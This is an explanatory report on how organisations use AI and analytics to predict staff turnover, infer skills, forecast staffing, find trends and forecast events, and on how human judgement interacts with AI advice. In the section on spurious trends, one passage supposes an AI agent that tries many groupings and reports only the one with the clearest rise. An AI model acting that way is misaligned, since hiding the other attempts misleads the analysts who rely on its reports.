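*Sensitivity* is the share of leavers the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of stayers it doesn't flag. At the chosen threshold they were 0.64 and 0.79, so J, which is their sum minus one, was 0.43. J weights the two equally, even though there are far more stayers than leavers. An employer that wants fewer false alarms would set the threshold higher and miss more leavers.

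In *Mitigating Attrition*, Vijayan (2025), a data scientist at Amazon, describes combining data from several HR systems to predict which employees will leave, then *calibrating* the scores so that about one in five people with a score of 20% actually leave. He claims that this approach lets organisations plan how to keep people and so reduces the cost of turnover. Whether it does depends on how managers use the scores, which measures of predictive accuracy do not capture.

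Language models have made it easier to use text because they can process an interview note directly. With older models, somebody first had to turn the note into columns of numbers. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) compares a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, given extra training for the task, with seven older methods. The comparison uses a well-known IBM dataset of fictional employees, so good results are weak evidence about a real workforce.

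*Machine learning with real-world HR data* (2024) used real records to study voluntary departures at a German federal agency with 20,000 employees. The most accurate model was a complex one that people could not easily follow, whereas two earlier studies on simulated data had found that complex models did little or no better than simple ones. An HR officer at the agency would have had to choose between more accurate predictions and predictions she could explain to the employee concerned. Software can produce an explanation afterwards, but according to the study, such explanations can mislead.

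### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Suppose the appliance company has 1,000 employees, 80 of whom will resign in the coming year. Suppose also that its model flags 70% of the people who will leave and clears 90% of those who will stay.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 92 | 148 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 828 | 852 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 148 employees the model flags as likely to leave, or 38%, actually do. The model wrongly flags just one in ten of the employees who stay, but there are so many of them that these false flags outnumber all the leavers. A manager who assumes that everyone on the list is about to resign will be wrong about most of them.

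The company's supplier could still truthfully advertise the model as 88% accurate, because it is right about 884 people out of 1,000. A model that predicted nobody would leave would be 92% accurate but useless. Accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, and most of the correct predictions here are about people who were not going to leave.

The share of people who leave is the *base rate*. The next table applies the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to workforces with different base rates.

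| Share who leave | People flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 370 | 85% | 81% | 55% |
| 8% | 148 | 38% | 88% | 92% |
| 1% | 106 | 7% | 90% | 99% |

When leavers are rarer, a turnover model's accuracy rises, but more of the employees it flags turn out to be false alarms. Results from a sample with unusually many leavers can therefore make the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. *Development of a Nurse Turnover Prediction Model in Korea Using Machine Learning* reports "high prediction rates" for a sample of 629 nurses who had resigned and 777 who had not. Leavers made up 45% of that sample, probably far more than a hospital loses in a year. A hospital that used the model on all its nurses should expect a larger share of false alarms than the study found.

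The physicians' data show the same problem at a real employer. The model flagged 427 monthly records in the test data, and the physician left within six months in only 30 of those cases (7%). The original article gave the model's accuracy as 97%, which Lopez, Li and colleagues (2024) lowered to 79% in a published *Correction*. A model that flagged nobody would have been about 98% accurate, because only 47 of the 1,967 test records preceded a departure.

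Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.82. This means the model gives a randomly chosen record that preceded a departure a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not about 82% of the time. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a model can have a respectable AUC even when 93% of its flags are wrong.

Fewer than 1% of the German agency's employees left voluntarily, which makes prediction especially difficult. The best model identified just over half of those who left. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, which measures agreement between prediction and outcome on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With so few leavers, these two results imply that fewer than one in five of the employees the model flagged actually left.

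Such flags are still somewhat informative. A flagged physician-month was about three times as likely as an average one to precede a departure. In the invented example, 38% of flagged employees leave, compared with about 3% of the rest. That may justify a small, friendly step, such as asking people how their work is going, but it hardly justifies denying somebody a promotion.

### Inferring skills from records

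Skills-inference software estimates employees' skills from their CVs, job titles, training records, project descriptions and sometimes performance reviews. It compares these records with a *taxonomy*, the employer's standard list of skills, and produces a profile for each person, often with a confidence score. Managers can then use the profiles to decide whom to consider for an internal vacancy or a course.

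Older software mostly looked for matching words, so it could miss an employee who wrote "rota" where the taxonomy said "shift scheduling". A language model can match the two terms because their meanings are similar. It can also infer skills that nobody wrote down, such as that someone who ran a warehouse for five years has probably handled a stocktake. This is a guess based on what warehouse managers typically do, and it may be wrong for a manager who left stocktakes to a colleague.

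Many employers have the information they need to find patterns in workforce skills, but they don't always use it well. In a survey of HR professionals by Kirchherr and colleagues, 85% said their organisation had a skills taxonomy. Only 57% combined organisation-wide planning with comprehensive records of skills, and 22% planned by skill rather than by job or group of jobs.

Skills inference is harder to evaluate than turnover prediction because employers record when people leave but have no comparable record of what they can do. If the software infers that a clerk can negotiate with suppliers, someone has to test her, watch her negotiate or ask people who have seen her do it. Comparing the inference with her manager's opinion shows only whether the two match. An independent evaluation would need to test skills directly and include people the software passed over, because it may miss skills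 missing from their profiles, such as those of an electrician who repairs the conveyor belt every month but has never updated his profile.

### Forecasting staffing needs

Staffing forecasts usually focus more on how much work there will be than on individual people. They use data on past workloads, seasonal patterns, absences, expected departures and the time each task takes. A statistical model projects the workload, and the employer works out how many people each role needs in each period. The employer then decides whether to hire, retrain or change shifts.

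Suppose the appliance company expects 12,000 customer messages in November, each taking ten minutes. That is 2,000 hours of work. If a clerk can spend 125 hours a month on messages, the company needs 16 clerks.

Suppose an AI agent then takes over a third of the messages. At the old average handling time, the company would need only 11 clerks for the remaining 8,000. But the agent will probably take the easy ones. If the rest average 15 minutes each, they will still take 2,000 hours, and the company will still need 16 clerks. A forecast based on past handling times would have led it to cut five jobs by mistake.

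Kirchherr and colleagues think single forecasts are becoming less reliable and recommend planning for several scenarios. Only 11% of the organisations in their survey forecast staffing three or more years ahead, and nearly two-thirds looked no more than 12 months ahead.

*Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a review of research, describes how a 15-bed ward in an American veterans' hospital used patients' data to guide nurse staffing. Researchers there used medical records to estimate how much physical strain each patient was under, first for 2,461 past patients and then for 117 current ones. The review reports that this helped the ward match its nurses to patients' needs. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small ward, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere.

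### Grouping themes in employee comments

A staff survey with an open question can produce thousands of comments, more than an HR department can comfortably read. *Text clustering* sorts them into groups without a predefined list of themes. A model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. A second algorithm groups the comments with similar lists, and a person then reads some from each group and names the group.

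Unlike supervised learning, clustering has no known answers to learn from. Suppose 400 of the appliance company's employees mention the warehouse in their comments. The software could put these comments in one group, or split them into complaints about overtime, cold and broken scanners. Neither grouping is simply correct, and an analyst usually has to choose how finely to divide the comments. If she chooses one large group, the board may read that people are "concerned about the warehouse" and never learn about the broken scanners.

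A language model can, in one step, propose themes in employee comments, assign comments to them and write a summary that an executive can read in two minutes. The summary may overstate a theme or leave out a rare one, and the convenience makes such mistakes easier to overlook. Employers can check the results by having people sort a few hundred randomly chosen comments by hand and comparing the two. People should also search separately for serious matters, such as a missing machine guard, which is urgent even if only three people out of 5,000 report it.

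Employers may use patterns in staff comments to make decisions that affect everyone, such as changing the overtime rules. These decisions may also affect individuals if a manager tries to work out who wrote each comment. In a team of four, a comment about returning from parental leave can identify its author even without her name.

### Where the patterns mislead

A model that predicts performance learns from records of past performance, which are often managers' ratings. Suppose the appliance company's managers have long rated the day shift above the night shift, mainly because they see the day shift at work. The model will predict that night-shift workers are weaker. It will also do well when tested, because the test compares its predictions with ratings from the same managers. Its scores would look objective but repeat the managers' past habit, and adding more years of ratings would not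 reveal the problem.

Records of departures are more reliable, but they can still group together people who left for different reasons. Lopez and colleagues did not know why the physicians had left. Of the 44 leavers, 19 were aged 65 or over, so the model was probably predicting retirement as well as dissatisfaction. A practice that used it to find burnt-out physicians would sometimes have found physicians who were planning to retire.

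Age, which is a legally protected trait in many places, was one of the items that most influenced the model's predictions. Deleting it from the data would not fully remove its influence, because length of service was also influential and is related to age. Someone with 30 years of service, for example, must be well over 35. An item that carries information about a protected trait is a *proxy*. Postcodes, career breaks and part-time hours can act as proxies, and a model that combines several of them may reconstruct the trait quite well. An employer can check for this by comparing the model's flags and errors across groups, but it needs to know who belongs to which group.

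Small groups cause a different kind of error. Nine of the physicians had no hiring date on file, and the model treated the missing date as a sign that they were more likely to leave. Nine people are too few to show whether it was, and a gap in a personnel file is a questionable reason to judge someone. The test of the whole model also rests on few people. Each physician who leaves produces about six monthly records before leaving, so the 47 such records in the test data could have come from as few as seven or eight people.

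Conditions can also change after a model is trained. The physicians' data cover the first waves of Covid-19, and Lopez and colleagues used the waves as inputs to their model. They tested the model on different physicians over the same period, so their results do not show how well it would predict the following year. The German study used a more demanding test, training its models on earlier months and testing them on the second half of 2020.

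Even an ordinary change in the job market can reduce the share of flags that are correct. In the survey by Kirchherr and colleagues, voluntary turnover was two percentage points lower than a year earlier, although the mix of countries had changed slightly. If turnover at the appliance company fell from 8% to 6%, the share of correct flags would fall from 38% to 31%, although the model would be just as good at telling leavers from stayers.

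Employees may change their behaviour once they know what the employer measures. In the physicians' case, a short time in the message inbox sometimes raised the risk score. A physician who knew this could have left her inbox open longer to hide that she was looking for another job, or closed it sooner in the hope of a retention bonus. The study used old records, so the physicians had no reason to do this. Employees could have a reason once a model was in daily use, so its makers would have to keep testing it on new data.

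Employers' most likely error is to mistake a correlation for a cause. An earlier study of physicians, *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity*, linked departures to low productivity. It suggests that physicians who plan to leave may wind down their practice beforehand, although it excluded each leaver's last three months of data. Physicians may also have left because they had too few patients to earn enough. A practice could help with that by sending them more patients, but if they were already winding down, it would be sending patients to someone about to leave.

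In the later model, more time in the health-record software generally went with a lower risk of leaving among physicians with up to ten years of service, but mostly with a higher risk among those with longer service. Lopez and colleagues hope that such findings will help practices choose what to change, but their method explains how the model arrived at a score, not why a physician left. To find out whether less paperwork keeps physicians in their jobs, a practice would have to reduce it for some of them and compare how many leave in each group.

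### Whether the tools improve decisions

Most of the evidence that these tools help comes from the people who use them. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said algorithmic management had improved their decisions, crediting more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often thought it had no effect on bias or increased it.

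In HR.com's *State of People Analytics 2025-26*, 45% of HR professionals agreed that their analytics led to better talent decisions and business outcomes, down from 57% two years earlier. The figures cover all analytics, much of it done in spreadsheets, and with 201 respondents a fall of this size is weak evidence on its own. The report also found that 93% of "leaders" in people analytics see better outcomes, compared with 13% of "laggards". However, it sorted respondents into those groups by asking how effective their own analytics were, so a gap between them is unsurprising.

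Many employers could not tell from their own records whether their use of AI and analytics was working. Among SHRM's respondents, 56% said their organisation did not formally measure the success of its AI investments. In HR.com's survey, only 31% rated their organisation as good or very good at measuring the effects of the actions it took in response to analytics.

The two studies of real departures used old data, so they tested whether a model could predict who would leave, but not whether acting on the prediction would have persuaded anyone to stay. An employer could test that by having the model flag people as usual and then offering help to a randomly chosen half of them. If the two halves left at the same rate, the help had no effect. If fewer of the helped half left, the employer would still need to find out whether offering help to everyone, or to people their managers had named, would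 have worked as well. Without such a test, even accurate predictions do not support a claim that a tool reduces turnover by some percentage.

### Effects on the people being measured

Employees bear part of the harm from these tools, including the majority of flagged employees, whom the model has flagged by mistake. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) reports that most algorithmic management in Europe assists managers rather than replacing them, but that it often makes work more intense even where people oversee it. Having a person make the final decision does little to help a warehouse worker if the system has already set the pace of work.

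Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools in the OECD survey had at least one concern about them. The most common concerns were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%). Concern was most widespread in the United States, where firms also used the most tools. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the OECD's longer paper on the same survey, adds that managers often thought the tools had made their own jobs more satisfying.

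Those are managers' views of how workers fare. A one-time survey of managers cannot show whether a tool raised stress or damaged trust. To find out, researchers would need to measure stress and trust among the workers themselves before and after employers introduced the tool, and preferably also at similar workplaces that did not introduce it.

In a survey of Finnish workers published by the think tank FEPS, fewer than half were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithmic management, or felt able to influence decisions about it. The report argues that algorithmic management need not harm workers' position or well-being, as long as workers know how their employer uses it.

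Employers seem more cautious about sensitive data, except in the United States. Firms in the four European countries were less likely to collect information about workers' location, health or conversations than about their working time. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools to penalise poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance.

But data that seem harmless when an employer collects them can become sensitive later. The physicians' software logged their activity as they cared for patients, and the researchers used the logs to predict who would quit. They removed the names first, and the German agency's data were also anonymous. To act on a prediction, a medical practice would have to restore the names. Its managers would then have a list of physicians who might be thinking of leaving, including many who were not and some who had not yet told their families.

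## How organisations use AI to find trends

*Trend analysis* studies how something changes over time across a market or a population, such as the share of job advertisements that ask for a skill, the demand for a product or the number of patents in a field. It differs from predictions about particular people, such as a list of physicians who may leave. Organisations also search news and research for early signs of change. Mantic, a British start-up that sells AI forecasts, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

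Analysts looked for trends before AI, but they could read only a small part of the material. A language model can go through all of it and turn it into counts. Finding out whether the counts show a trend takes further analysis, much of it ordinary statistics.

### From job advertisements to a trend

Suppose a technical college is considering a course in data analysis and wants to know whether employers increasingly ask for that skill. Its analyst starts by collecting job advertisements, often in very large numbers. *Skill-Driven Certification Pathways* (2025) used about 2.5 million from a single year, and *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) used more than 14 million from Chinese recruitment sites. The analyst also has to remove duplicates, because employers post the same vacancy in several places.

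Next, software extracts the skills from each advertisement. This is difficult because employers often imply a skill without naming it. For example, an advertisement for someone to "turn our sales figures into monthly reports" implies data analysis. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) observes that most extraction methods pick out isolated phrases and ignore the wider context. To address this, *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* used a language model to write realistic sentences that imply each skill, then trained its extraction system on them.

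Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Skill Extraction via LLM-Centric Multi-Module Framework*, report that language models extracting job skills from text often mark the wrong words or invent skills, especially with rare terms and unfamiliar sectors. The researchers sharply reduced the invented skills by giving the model labelled examples and standard definitions, and by having a fixed program check its output.

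The usual measure of accuracy here is the *F1 score*,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

*Prompt Engineer* (2025) reports that one model with extra training in finding skills scored 0.648 on a standard test. A system would score 0.65 if it found 65 of 100 skills and wrongly marked 35 other phrases. This error rate need not distort a trend if it stays the same from year to year. But if employers change how they write job advertisements, the error rate may change too, and this could be mistaken for a change in demand.

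The analyst then groups terms such as "data analytics" and "analysing data" under one heading, usually from a standard list. *Skill-Driven Certification Pathways* ended up with 11,210 distinct skills. A fixed list has no entry for a skill that has just appeared, so it works worst for new skills, which a college would most like to learn about early.

The counts also need adjusting for changes in the sample. In this invented example, a recruitment site that specialises in office jobs joins the data in the second year.

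| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 2,000 advertisements, 20% ask for data analysis | 5,000 advertisements, 20% ask |
| Shop and warehouse jobs | 8,000 advertisements, 5% ask | 5,000 advertisements, 5% ask |
| All jobs | 8% ask | 12.5% ask |

The overall share rises by more than half, although neither kind of employer has changed its requirements. To correct for this, the analyst weights the second year's figures by the first year's mix of jobs, which gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% and removes the apparent trend.

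Finally, the analyst checks whether any remaining rise is larger than ordinary fluctuation. Suppose the adjusted share had gone from 8% to 9%. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large. It would be about 1% here if all the advertisements were independent. But a supermarket chain may post the same text for 300 branches, so one manager who adds a line to the template could move the share by up to three percentage points. It is safer to compare the rise with how much the share moved in earlier years. If it often went up or down by a point, the college has learned very little from this rise.

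### Why many reported trends can be noise

The college would probably test many skills at once. In another invented example, an analyst tests 400 skills, of which 30 have a real trend. The test has 80% *power*, meaning it detects 80% of real trends, and it wrongly flags 5% of the skills that have none. It therefore flags 24 real trends and 18 or 19 spurious ones (5% of 370). About 44% of the trends in the analyst's report are spurious, for the same reason that most of a turnover model's flags can be wrong.

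Statisticians commonly use two corrections. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a skill counts only if its p-value is below 0.0125%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported trends, here to 10%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 10% × rank/400, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. If all 30 real trends are equally strong and the tests are independent, the results are roughly as follows.

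| | Real trends found | Spurious trends | Share of the report that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24 | 18–19 | 44% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 14 | 1–2 | 9% |
| Bonferroni | 4–5 | almost none | 1% |

The corrections also make the analyst miss more real trends, 16 with the milder one and about 25 with the stricter one, compared with six before. A college can tolerate some false trends if it only wants a list of skills to discuss with local employers, but probably not if it is about to hire teachers.

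The analyst could also test the flagged skills again on the next year's advertisements. If the real trends continue at the same strength, about 19 real trends and one spurious one will pass. This is a better result than either correction gives, but the college has to wait a year for it.

All these methods require an accurate count of the tests. An AI agent can try 50 ways of grouping the terms in an afternoon and present the one with the clearest rise. If it doesn't report the other 49, the analyst will correct for 400 tests instead of 20,000.

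### How well language models find themes in text

Much of what organisations want to track has no standard list of terms. Some of the best evidence on how well AI handles such material comes from two British government tools for public consultations, because their makers compared them with people on real responses. Both tools propose themes for each question and then assign the themes to individual responses. Counting the responses under each theme every year would show trends.

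The Department for Transport built its consultation analysis tool with the Alan Turing Institute and had used it on 200,000 responses by the time it published *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The department compared the tool's answers with the analysis of people who had not seen them. It also tested the tool in live consultations, where officials started from its answers and corrected them.

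| | People worked separately | People corrected the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the people's themes that the tool found | about 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different consultations, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But anchoring could explain the gap, because officials on the live consultations saw the tool's answers first. The first column better shows what the tool can do alone, though it doesn't measure only the tool's errors, since human analysts also disagree with each other. Where the department could compare, the tool usually agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

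The other tool, Consult, comes from a government team called the Incubator for AI. The team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Consult's F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The incubator concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

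This comparison favours the tool, though. The reviewers saw Consult's themes and ticked or unticked them, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have given Consult a perfect score. When two reviewers edit the same set of themes separately, their versions also tend to differ more from each other than from the original. The reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on a response, enough to read a short comment, and took longer over long ones. They added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult's main fault seems to be missing themes.

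For many purposes such errors matter little. Correcting Consult's assignments moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the ranking. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) covers Consult's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult again ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did, with an F1 score of 0.76. Errors may matter more for rare themes. The ranking test on the benefits consultation left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses, and *Prompt Engineer* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT reproduced concrete themes better than subtle ones.

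Officials still do a lot by hand. Computer Weekly reported that officials in Scotland refined the list of themes and, because this was the first live use, reviewed every response. At the Department for Transport, officials read a random sample of responses, correct and add to the proposed themes, and later choose quotations and write up the findings. Checking how individual responses were assigned to themes is optional. The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

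The department also calculates how many responses someone must read to be about 95% confident that no main theme is missing. In a simplified version of this calculation, a reader needs 59 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a point that 5% of people raise, and about 600 if only 0.5% raise it. A sample can therefore miss rare but urgent points, like the missing machine guard in a staff survey, so these need a separate search.

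### How well AI systems forecast events

Counting past events does not tell an organisation what will happen next. Forecasting tournaments test prediction with questions about events that have not happened yet, so neither people nor AI systems can look up the answers. Typical AI entrants search the news, use one or more language models to estimate a probability, and combine the estimates.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. There were hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000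 on the winning system, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

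| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) acknowledges in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A small gap also does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, when both teams answered the same 99 questions, Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the gap at −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either team.

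A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them.

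Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects strongly to this comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but research does show that teams of forecasters outperform individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

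ForecastBench also illustrates the problem of multiple tests. By August it had tested 527 forecasters, both human and AI. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared their forecasts on market questions with the market prices they had been given. After correction for the number of tests, no forecaster had beaten the price, including the top AI system and the superforecasters' median. An organisation that can already see a market price for its question may therefore gain little by paying for a forecast, but most of its questions will have no such price.

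### What the forecasting questions leave out

The Cup covers about four months, so it gives little evidence of how well AI can forecast over the 20 years that a company will use a factory. Its questions also need clear answers on a set date. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varied with what they were asked, so success on tournament questions may not carry over to a company's own.

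Organisations often want to know what will happen if they do something. A *conditional* forecast estimates how likely one event is if another occurs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions, and its experts thought in late 2026 that the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

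Even a correct conditional forecast can reflect a correlation rather than a cause, as with the physicians' departures. If the appliance company usually cuts oven prices when sales are weak, sales will tend to be low in months with a discount, even if the discounts increase sales.

AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Anyone who uses an AI system to forecast demand for AI-related skills, as the college might, should probably allow for a larger error than the system's record in other fields suggests.

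### When many organisations use the same systems

If ten companies get the same forecast, each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. How much the agreement is worth depends on whether their errors are independent. For n equally good forecasts, each with a typical error of σ and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the average has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ten forecasts each have a typical error of 10 points, their average is off by about 3 points when the errors are independent, but by about 9 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the average is barely more accurate than a single forecast. Companies that rely on similar forecasts could then all make the same mistake. For example, ten appliance makers that trust the same forecast of demand for air fryers may all build too many.

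Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts converge. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. It also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market-based sources. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ, so many of the weaker systems may have made the same errors. Alternatively, the combined forecasts may just have been too cautious.

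This evidence is about forecasts and does not show that companies have made the same bad decision because of them. GPT-4.5 is also an old model. The risk is still plausible, because hedge funds already buy these forecasts and many suppliers build on the same few language models. Some developers try to reduce it. One open-source entrant in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models. A company can also ask its own analysts for a forecast before they see the system's, which takes little effort and shows how much the two forecasts differ.

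### What the trend leaves open

Someone has to choose which questions to forecast. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Mantic's co-founder says that AI systems can now write their own questions too. A company may soon have thousands of forecasts about its market but none about the problem that should worry it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with another forecasting start-up, suggests that the main difficulty may be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

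The data may also leave out relevant people. Data from job advertisements leaves out work that people find through friends, and it may miss a small repair shop that advertises with a card in its window. Consult was about equally accurate on responses from people with and without a disability, which is reassuring. But it could not analyse the views of disabled people who never heard of the consultation or found the form too hard to complete.

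An organisation that finds an accurate trend still has to decide whether to follow it. If fewer customers ask the appliance company for repairs every year, it could close its workshop. It could also lower its repair prices, either because they may have caused the decline or because it would rather sell ovens that last. The choice depends on the company's purpose, which its forecasts cannot determine.

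Finally, the organisation has to decide beforehand what would count as being wrong. A common measure for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Events with a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten, so one miss proves little, and an organisation needs dozens of scored forecasts before it can judge a system. For a single large decision, the organisation can set a condition instead. The college might write down that it will close the data-analysis course if the adjusted share of advertisements is back below 8% in two years, and name the person who will check.

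## What human judgement adds to an AI recommendation about a person

The college could write down the figure at which it would close its course. A manager with a list of employees who may resign also needs to decide how likely a resignation must be before it is worth paying somebody to stay. The model that produced the list cannot supply that figure, because it depends on what a resignation would cost and on whether the payment would prevent one.

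### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate two parts of a decision, prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to estimate how likely each possible situation is. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. For example, a bank can predict whether a card payment is fraudulent. If it were certain, it would know whether to allow the payment. Because it is usually unsure, it also has to judge how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer, compared with letting a thief's payment through.

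In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one without knowing which of two situations has arisen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two situations are equally likely and the safe action is worth 0. In each situation, the risky action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Prediction reveals which situation has arisen, and judgement reveals what the risky action is worth in each.

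| Average value of the decision | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement | 0 | 0 |
| Judgement | 2.5 | 5 |

Prediction alone is worth nothing here, because knowing the situation doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the action would be worth in it. Judgement alone is worth something, because a quarter of the time the risky action turns out to be right in both situations. Prediction adds 2.5 for someone who has already made the judgement. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

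The same three economists qualify this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

### When to act on a prediction

Let p be the probability that an employee will leave, C the cost of acting, L the loss if she leaves, and e the share of leavers whom the action would persuade to stay. Acting gains p × e × L on average and costs C, so it is worthwhile when

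p > C / (e × L).

The appliance company's model flagged 148 of 1,000 employees, and 56 of those flagged (38%) were going to leave. Suppose replacing an employee costs €60,000 and the company can pay each flagged employee €5,000 to stay.

| | Payment keeps one leaver in four | Payment keeps one leaver in five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which paying is worthwhile | 33% | 42% |
| Cost of paying all 148 | €740,000 | €740,000 |
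| Resignations prevented | 14 | about 11 |
| Replacement costs avoided | €840,000 | €672,000 |
| Net result | +€100,000 | −€68,000 |

The company should pay in the first case and not in the second, although the prediction is the same in both. At 38%, the payment has to retain at least 22% of the people who would otherwise leave to cover its cost. This is a question of cause and effect, so the company can answer it only with a trial. The effect may also differ between people. An employee who has already signed a contract elsewhere might have a very high score but be impossible to keep.

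The 38% is an average, so the company can do better if the individual scores are reliable. Suppose half of the flagged employees have a 50% chance of leaving and the other half about 26%. Paying only the riskier half would gain about €74,000 even if the payment persuades just one in five would-be leavers to stay, because 50% is above the 42% threshold.

Neither number reflects fairness to the employees who were not on the list. A packer might learn that the colleague beside her received €5,000 because a model rated him at risk of resigning. She might resign over it, or conclude that she could get the same payment by seeming ready to leave. The company could add an estimate of these costs to C. But a manager might think it wrong to pay two people differently for the same work because of a risk score, even if nobody found out. The company could instead divide the same €740,000 equally among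 all 1,000 employees, giving each €740. That would probably prevent fewer resignations, and the manager has to decide how many extra resignations equal treatment is worth.

### When people copy a system's bias

Most of the evidence on how people use AI advice about other people comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online recruits in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and earlier raters had found these four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations.

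Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured the White candidates for well-paid jobs. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models and reversed it to create the moderate bias against White candidates.

| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
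|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants resisted slightly but still followed them about nine times in ten. Even those who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor had often shifted towards them. Hiring experience made no measurable difference.

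The experiment's design made the AI's advice easy to follow. Participants had four equally good candidates and little time, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie, and no single choice made the shortlist worse. An employer who breaks every tie in favour of the same group still discriminates. But the experiment does not show how often people would follow a recommendation for a clearly weaker candidate, because the simulated AI never made one. The participants were also not hiring for a real job.
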